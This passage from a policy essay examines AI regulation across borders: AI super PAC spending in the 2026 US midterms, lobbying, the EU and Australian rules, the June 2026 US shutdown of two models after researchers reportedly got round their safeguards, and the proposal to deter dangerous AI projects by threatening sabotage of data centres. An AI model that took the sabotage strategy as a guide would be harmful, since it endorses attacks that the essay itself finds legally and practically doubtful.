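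AI was not the main issue for most voters either. The AP Voter Poll surveyed about 80,000 voters in all fifty states (PBS News, *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms*, 2026). About 4 in 10 called the economy the country's most important issue, and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy (PBS News, *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues*, 2026). Voters who cared about AI also had trouble knowing which party to choose. Labow reports that 23 percent of adults trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more and 39 percent trusted neither.

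The clearest contest over AI safety was a Democratic primary in New York City in June, in which Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, lost to Micah Lasher. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is little evidence that voters prefer permissive rules.

### Election spending and lobbying

Much of the money in that primary came from super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. It spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, by Stan's account. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards, spent about $15 million supporting him.

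AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats over the whole cycle. In total, developers, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and to groups that don't disclose their donors, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). Some of those gifts came with limits, such as Anthropic's stipulation that millions of dollars it gave to a nonprofit linked to Public First could not be spent on elections (Sledge, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, 2026).

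The side backed by AI and cryptocurrency super PACs lost nine of the twelve competitive November races called by the morning after the vote, according to White (2026) in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*. Sledge found that only 5 percent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, and the largest network mostly chose safe seats.

So the claim that the industry bought permissive rules through elections is weak, because its companies were divided and the side that wanted fewer rules often lost. But election results can't show whether the spending deterred legislators from proposing rules. A legislator who saw Bores face $8 million in opposition spending might decide not to sponsor a safety bill, and nobody would record that decision.

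Technology companies lobby elected officials after they take office. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI nearly doubled its federal lobbying spending to $2.22 million and Anthropic nearly tripled its own to $3.53 million, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which cites the Financial Times. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, roughly as much as in earlier years. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*).

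These sums prove that companies had access to legislators and made an effort to influence them, but not that they succeeded. Risse says that corporate lobbying has blocked federal laws on privacy and platform accountability for more than two decades. That is plausible, but the parties have also disagreed about the content of such laws, and the two causes are hard to separate. The access is itself a problem for democratic equality, because a few companies can put their case to legislators far more often than ordinary voters can. People abroad have even less influence. The nurse in Nairobi cannot vote in American elections, and American law bars foreign nationals from spending on them, including on advertisements.

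### Governments that act against the polls

Elected governments don't have to follow polls. When France abolished the death penalty in 1981, a poll found that 62 percent of the public wanted to keep it. But François Mitterrand had said before his election as president that he opposed it, and parliament debated and passed the bill, so the abolition was still democratic. A government that thought the public's fear of AI was exaggerated could defend permissive rules in the same way.

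A government that acts against the polls would still have to do what Mitterrand did in France, where he told voters his position in advance and asked parliament for a recorded vote. A government that keeps frontier AI unlicensed because Congress is deadlocked has acted against the polls without taking responsibility for it.

A better reply from defenders is that voters rank the issue low. When Navigator Research asked Americans to choose the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on, 21 percent included AI, while 61 percent included inflation and the cost of living. People often tell pollsters that they want more regulation of something but then vote based on the cost of living, so representatives who put the cost of living first are doing what voters asked for.

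That is a reason for Congress to take up other issues first, but voters who rank AI low haven't thereby approved the risk, and they may not have thought about it. The figure is also rising quickly, from 7 percent in December 2025 to 11 percent in August 2026 and 21 percent in October, so a defence that relies on public indifference may fail before the next election.

### Countries without competitive elections

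China's leaders cannot defend their AI rules as democratically chosen. Risse describes Chinese digital law as extensive but subordinate to "national security" and "social stability", which in practice means Communist Party control. Cities such as Shenzhen have their own, somewhat more permissive AI rules, but the central government authorised these experiments and can end them.

The Chinese public may nevertheless like the result. In a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 83 percent of Chinese respondents said that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent of Americans. Online samples in China overrepresent urban and educated people, and some respondents may hesitate to criticise a technology their government promotes. Even if the figure is accurate, the people expressing approval had no way to refuse. Officials did invite public comments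 on the Interim Measures in 2023 and softened the draft before adopting it, but the public did not vote on it.

A Chinese citizen has no more of a vote on Beijing's AI rules than the nurse in Nairobi does. China's government can claim sovereignty over its own policy, as Russia's does, and international law gives it the same rights and duties as an elected government. But it cannot say that the people it endangers at home agreed to the risk.

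An undemocratic government can still legitimately complain about another country's rules, because its citizens have as much interest in not dying in a pandemic as anyone else. A permissive democracy that dismissed the complaint because a dictator made it would be punishing people who have no say over its rules for also having no say over their own government. But the dictator cannot credibly accept a risk on their behalf in return for money or access to chips.

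### What a better vote would change

The weaknesses in the American record most undermine the claim that foreigners who ask for stricter rules are overriding voters who are willing to take risks. Two-thirds of Americans say they want more regulation, so an Australian minister who asks the US government for it may be closer to American opinion than that government is. But the minister doesn't represent Americans, and a poll doesn't give any foreign government authority over them.

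Suppose the permissive country in the hypothetical case fixes every flaw. It bans political donations from AI companies, publishes all incident reports and holds a referendum after a year of debate about nothing else. Everyone understands the odds, 60 percent vote for the project, and the law requires another referendum in two years. The 40 percent who lost have about as good a reason to accept the result as democracy can offer.

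The neighbouring country still has 5 expected deaths a year, and in the version where the project saves no one abroad, its people get nothing in return. The referendum shows that voters, not a company or a careless official, made the decision. The voters also have less of an excuse than people who never heard about the danger, because they studied the figures and approved the project knowing that half of the expected deaths would be next door.

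## What a country with stricter rules may do in response

After the referendum, the neighbouring country's government still has to decide how to respond to a project that its own people never approved. Its options range from stockpiling vaccines to bombing the data centre. The mildest responses need little justification because the government acts only on its own territory. Harsher ones need better evidence of the danger, and some are lawful only if the permissive country has already broken the law.

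| Response | Must the permissive country have broken the law? | Effect on AI development abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger defences at home | No | None |
| Demands for notice and consultation | No | May lead to extra precautions |
| Conditions on market access | No | Affects only developers that want the market |
| Liability claims | No, but the developer must be liable | Small, unless the developer has assets within reach |
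| Trade and export restrictions | No, unless they break a trade agreement | Large, if the strict country supplies something essential |
| Countermeasures | Yes | Puts pressure on the government |
| Force | Yes, normally by an armed attack | Might stop a project for a time |

### Defences and warnings

A country can protect its own hospitals without other countries' permission. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) describes two pilots in which frontier AI helped to find and fix over a thousand potential vulnerabilities in British government systems. Officials are also planning for serious incidents involving AI agents. The repairs help protect Britain wherever an attack comes from, but British taxpayers pay for them. Britain also depends on American and Chinese models, as Smith (2026) points out in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over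 foreign AI firms*, so a foreign government could cut off the tools Britain uses to defend itself.

Early warning gives a country time to defend itself. In 1986, radiation detectors at a Swedish power station revealed the Chernobyl accident before Moscow announced it. Five months later, governments adopted a treaty requiring early notification of nuclear accidents that could affect other countries. A similar rule for AI agents would be a small burden, and even people who defend each country's right to set its own rules could accept it, since the permissive country's parliament would still decide whether a project goes ahead. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian inquiry that the company would support mandatory reporting, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). But a duty to report incidents doesn't stop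 any project, and a warning is of little use to a country that has no defence against the danger.

### How domestic law reaches foreign developers

The EU's AI Act applies to a Californian developer that sells in Europe, wherever it trains its models. Article 2 covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, and foreign companies whose AI systems produce output that people use in the Union. Article 54 requires developers of general-purpose models outside the Union to appoint a representative inside it, who keeps the model's documentation and cooperates with the authorities. European officials can therefore question the developer's representative in Europe and bar its models from the European market.

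Such a law can also protect people elsewhere, if companies find it cheaper to build one model to the strictest standard than to build several. In *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*, Caputo, Belfield and colleagues (2024) hoped that the bill Britain was then preparing would have this "London Effect". They also suggested that the bill cover any company whose systems could foreseeably do substantial harm in Britain, which could include a developer with no British customers. They meant this as a backstop for cases where Britain could not rely on credible foreign regulators.

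Two years later Britain still has no such law. The government wants an international agreement first (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, said that no single country could pass a law to regulate frontier AI on its own, and that Britain might lose access to the best models if it tried (Constantin, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, 2026). The Labour MP Liam Byrne disagrees, arguing that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

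Reynolds's worry has some support. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that, compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in Britain and 11 percent in the EU. But Britain had no frontier AI law to cause its delays, so the EU's stricter rules might explain the 4-point difference, though probably not the other 7 points. That would be a small loss in return for the powers the EU has gained, but developers might delay or withhold more releases if the rules became stricter.

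In October, British ministers proposed an amendment to a cyber security bill that would let them inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world, Smith reports. The amendment could cover a developer if, for example, a British energy company relied on its model.

Britain's AI Security Institute tests unreleased models only because developers let it. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which Byrne chairs, lists the lack of a legal right to this access among ten gaps in British law. Constantin reports that officials fear a new regulator might end the voluntary access. The government has to decide whether to risk an arrangement that works today to get one that developers couldn't withdraw from so easily.

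### Why these laws miss development abroad

Product laws work because the seller wants access to the strict country's market. A laboratory that is only training a model may want nothing from France or Australia. The AI Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Once a company sells a powerful model in Europe, it must assess the dangers of both developing and using the model. But an agent that the developer never sells, like the one in the Medicare case, can fall outside the Act altogether.

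A parliament could write a law without that exclusion, but it couldn't send anyone to another country to enforce it. In the *Lotus* case (1927), the Permanent Court of International Justice held that states may often legislate about conduct abroad but may not exercise their power on another state's territory without permission.

A strict country could refuse to let a company sell anything there until the company made all its training safe, including the training of models it never sells. Trade law may allow this. The United States once banned shrimp imports from countries whose fleets did not protect sea turtles. In 1998, the World Trade Organization's appeal judges found that the United States had applied the ban unfairly. In 2001 they accepted a revised version, after the United States had tried in good faith to negotiate and had let other countries protect turtles in their own ways. A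 different trade agreement covers AI services, but it has a similar exception for protecting life and health.

Requiring safer training as a condition of market access works only if the market is large enough that leaving it would cost the developer more than complying. Suppose a developer makes $20 billion a year in profit, 2 percent of it in Australia and 20 percent in the European Union, and safer training would cost it $1 billion a year. If Australia set this condition, the developer would leave, because it would lose only $400 million a year. Leaving the EU would cost it $4 billion a year, so it would do better to comply there. A developer with no customers in either place would have no reason to comply.

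### Australia's planned law

Australia is trying to use what influence it has through rules, announced on 10 November, that would apply to AI companies operating in the country, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* reports that the rules would require security controls during development as well as deployment. As announced, they would therefore cover some of what the EU's Act leaves out. Developers would also have to assess risks, accept independent evaluation of their models, publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents quickly. Australia's AI Safety Institute would carry out the evaluations, according to Information Age.

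None of this is law yet. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, reports that the government expects to legislate in early 2027, but that as of 21 November it had not published a bill or said how large the penalties would be. The proposed crime of failing to prevent harm by one's own model has no timetable. A parliamentary committee has since backed the planned regulator in its final report, but its recommendations don't bind the government (Dynamic Business, *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*).

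The same committee also identified Australia's land and electricity as a source of influence. In October it advised that companies should be allowed to train new models in Australia only if security agencies see the models early, Xinhua reports. Its final report also recommends conditions on such companies, according to Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*. Officials could enforce these conditions directly because the computers would be in Australia, but a developer that disliked the conditions could train elsewhere.

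OpenAI has Australian customers and is helping to build a large data centre near Sydney, so an Australian fine would matter to it. A start-up with no business in Australia could ignore one. Prosecutors would also struggle to have its executives extradited, because countries usually extradite people only for conduct that both countries treat as a crime.

### Suing the developer

Damages may be easier to enforce abroad than fines. Statutes in California and most other American states let courts enforce money judgments from foreign courts, but exclude fines and other penalties. A Californian court might therefore order a developer to pay an Australian hospital the damages an Australian court had awarded, but it would probably not enforce an Australian regulator's fine.

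Even so, claimants who win damages may not be able to collect them. Ecuador's courts ordered the oil company Chevron to pay about $9.5 billion for pollution in the Amazon. Chevron had almost no assets in Ecuador, and in 2014 an American judge ruled that the claimants' lawyers had obtained the judgment by fraud and blocked its enforcement in the United States. A country with stricter rules can make future claims easier to collect by requiring developers to keep insurance or assets on its territory as a condition of selling there.

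Liability can give developers a reason to take care, and a country can impose it without accusing the permissive country of anything. It is least effective against the worst dangers, such as a pandemic, because a company couldn't pay for the damage.

### Export restrictions and the shutdown of June 2026

A country may generally refuse to supply a project that endangers it, unless a trade agreement says otherwise. Refusing supplies can affect development abroad much more than closing a market does. The Dutch company ASML, for example, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. But export restrictions also hurt people who have endangered nobody. American chip rules announced in January 2025 limited sales even to NATO allies such as Portugal, until a new administration withdrew them that May (Nayyar, 2026, *‘It is a Riddle, Wrapped in a Mystery, inside an Enigma’*).

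The US shutdown of two leading models in June 2026 imposed similar burdens. In a letter on 12 June, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't limit access to Americans, so it disabled both models for everyone. Rasser reports that the order came after Amazon researchers claimed to have got round the models' safeguards. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern.

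Washington had not consulted its allies. By late June it had allowed more than a hundred American companies and agencies to use Mythos 5 again, Nayyar reports, while Fable 5 returned to all customers only after 18 days. Security teams abroad therefore lacked tools that American teams were already getting back. President Macron of France called the controls "strictly nationalist". The controls' legal basis was also doubtful, because a foreigner who uses a model on an American server doesn't take the software out of the country. One of Anthropic's customers sued on 23 June.

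The United States is usually the permissive country, but here it restricted models that others wanted to keep using. If the models were as dangerous as it feared, the shutdown protected foreigners too, but they couldn't judge that because the government hadn't published its evidence. The episode strengthened calls in Europe for home-grown AI. If every country that fears losing access builds its own frontier models, more developers will be able to make a catastrophic mistake. A strict country can avoid some of these problems by publishing its reasons, warning foreign users and exempting services such as hospitals.

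### Countermeasures

Closing a market or refusing an export licence is unfriendly but usually lawful, and lawyers call it retorsion. A countermeasure, such as suspending part of a trade agreement, would normally be unlawful and is allowed only in response to another state's breach of international law.

The International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility set conditions on countermeasures. The injured state must first ask the other state to comply with its obligations, and must offer to negotiate unless it has to act urgently. Its countermeasures must be proportionate to the injury and, as far as possible, reversible, and they must stop once the other state complies. They may not involve force or violate fundamental human rights.

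The neighbour in the hypothetical case would first have to show that the permissive country had failed to exercise due diligence. A permissive law alone would not prove this, but a refusal to assess the danger abroad or answer questions about it would be evidence of it. If the neighbour suspended a treaty because it had misjudged the law, it would itself be in the wrong.

In 1989, Hungary abandoned its part of a joint dam project with Czechoslovakia on the Danube because it feared environmental damage, and Czechoslovakia responded by diverting most of the river. The International Court of Justice ruled against both sides in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* (1997). It found Czechoslovakia's diversion disproportionate, and it rejected Hungary's plea of necessity, which requires a grave and imminent danger, because the danger was too uncertain. A government that broke a treaty over the risks of frontier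 AI would also have difficulty showing that the danger was certain enough.

### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that states can deter one another's most dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. The paper, by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang, calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

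Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang consider projects that aim at superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They argue that if a rival's project succeeds, the rival may dominate every other country, and if the rival loses control of it, everyone may die. Other powers would therefore rather disable the project than wait for either outcome. They could start with spying and escalate to having hackers quietly spoil the training, attacking the power supply and, in the extreme, bombing the data centre. A government that expects this response has less reason to start such a project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think data centres are so easy to sabotage that this deterrence already exists, and they want governments to make it stable.

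Critics fear that sabotage could start a war. Nuclear powers usually threaten to retaliate after an attack, but here a state threatens to strike before it is attacked. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reply that governments should make the steps of escalation clear in advance, so nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a larger war. They also want states to develop better cyberattacks, so they have less need for missiles, and to build data centres away from cities. Making the steps clear would reduce misunderstandings, but a government that knew an attack was limited might still retaliate.

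In the hypothetical case, the project causes 10 expected deaths a year across the two countries. If a strike on it had a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a war that killed a million people, the strike would cause 100 expected deaths, as many as the project would cause in ten years. But if the yearly chance of an AI disaster were 1 in 100, the project would cause 10,000 expected deaths a year, and the strike would look much better by this measure. The case for sabotage therefore depends heavily on the estimated chance of disaster, which experts disagree about.

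A state might also attack the wrong project. Suppose that one in fifty large projects is dangerous, and that a spy agency flags 90 percent of the dangerous projects and 5 percent of the harmless ones. Nearly three-quarters of the flagged projects would be harmless. Sabotage can also spread beyond its target. The Stuxnet virus, which damaged Iranian centrifuges, also infected tens of thousands of computers in other countries.

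Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose addressing the problem of error with greater transparency, including inspections in which AI systems would check a project without revealing its secrets. This would help if rivals agreed to it, but rivals that accepted such inspections would already have much of what they needed for a common minimum standard, and might not need the threats.

The legal objection is harder to answer. The UN Charter bans threats of force as well as force itself, and a dangerous AI project is not in itself an armed attack that would justify self-defence. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 to stop it from being used for nuclear weapons, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. Iraq then pursued a larger, secret weapons programme. Quieter sabotage might not count as force, but it would still usually need a legal justification, such as the rules on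 countermeasures. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reply mainly that rivals will have the means and motive to sabotage one another anyway, which may be correct but doesn't make the sabotage lawful.

### Countries without frontier developers

Deterrence by sabotage is mainly an option for great powers. Kenya, for example, can't credibly threaten a Californian data centre, and its market is too small to change how a large developer trains its models. On its own, it can strengthen its defences, ask for warnings and seek an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice through the General Assembly.

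Some countries without leading developers have much more influence. The Netherlands could restrict the machines that chipmakers need, though the United States could retaliate, partly because those machines contain American components. The European Union has a market that developers want but hosts little AI computing power. Nayyar cites an estimate that in mid-2025 it had 4.8 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, compared with 74 percent in the United States. The EU can therefore set conditions for products much more easily than for training.

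Joint action would help smaller countries most. If ten countries that each supplied 2 percent of the profit in the earlier example set the same conditions, they would have as much influence as the European Union. They would also share the risk that worries Reynolds, which is that developers might withhold their best models, including those that help defenders. The countries would need to decide beforehand whether they could manage without those models, because developers would not believe a threat from countries that could not do without them.

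### Whether a democratic vote should limit the response

International law protects countries with permissive AI rules equally, whether they are democracies or dictatorships. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that no state may coerce another over matters that the other has a right to decide freely. But a country isn't entirely free to decide how much danger it imposes on others, however it makes that decision.

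A fair vote makes some responses harder to justify morally. Voters can change their minds, so a foreign government can publish its evidence, speak to legislators and argue its case before the next referendum. While it can still do this, it can hardly claim that sabotage is its last resort. A dictator is harder to persuade, but attacking a dictatorship's data centre could start a war just as easily.

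The vote also makes other responses easier to justify. Citizens who knowingly approved the danger share responsibility for it, so tariffs that raise their prices are fairer than the same tariffs on people whose dictator never consulted them. But the 40 percent who voted against the project would also pay higher prices, as would families with children too young to vote. The stricter country therefore has reason to restrict the developer's sales before it restricts trade with the whole country.

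In the hypothetical case, waiting two years for the next referendum would also mean 10 expected deaths in the neighbouring country. Few people would think that enough to justify bombing a data centre, but it could easily justify the neighbour closing its own market at once, which would not overrule anyone's vote. If a disaster were likely before the next referendum, the chance to persuade voters would be worth much less.

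Since Congress has never voted on licensing frontier AI, Australia could press it to do so without overriding any national vote.
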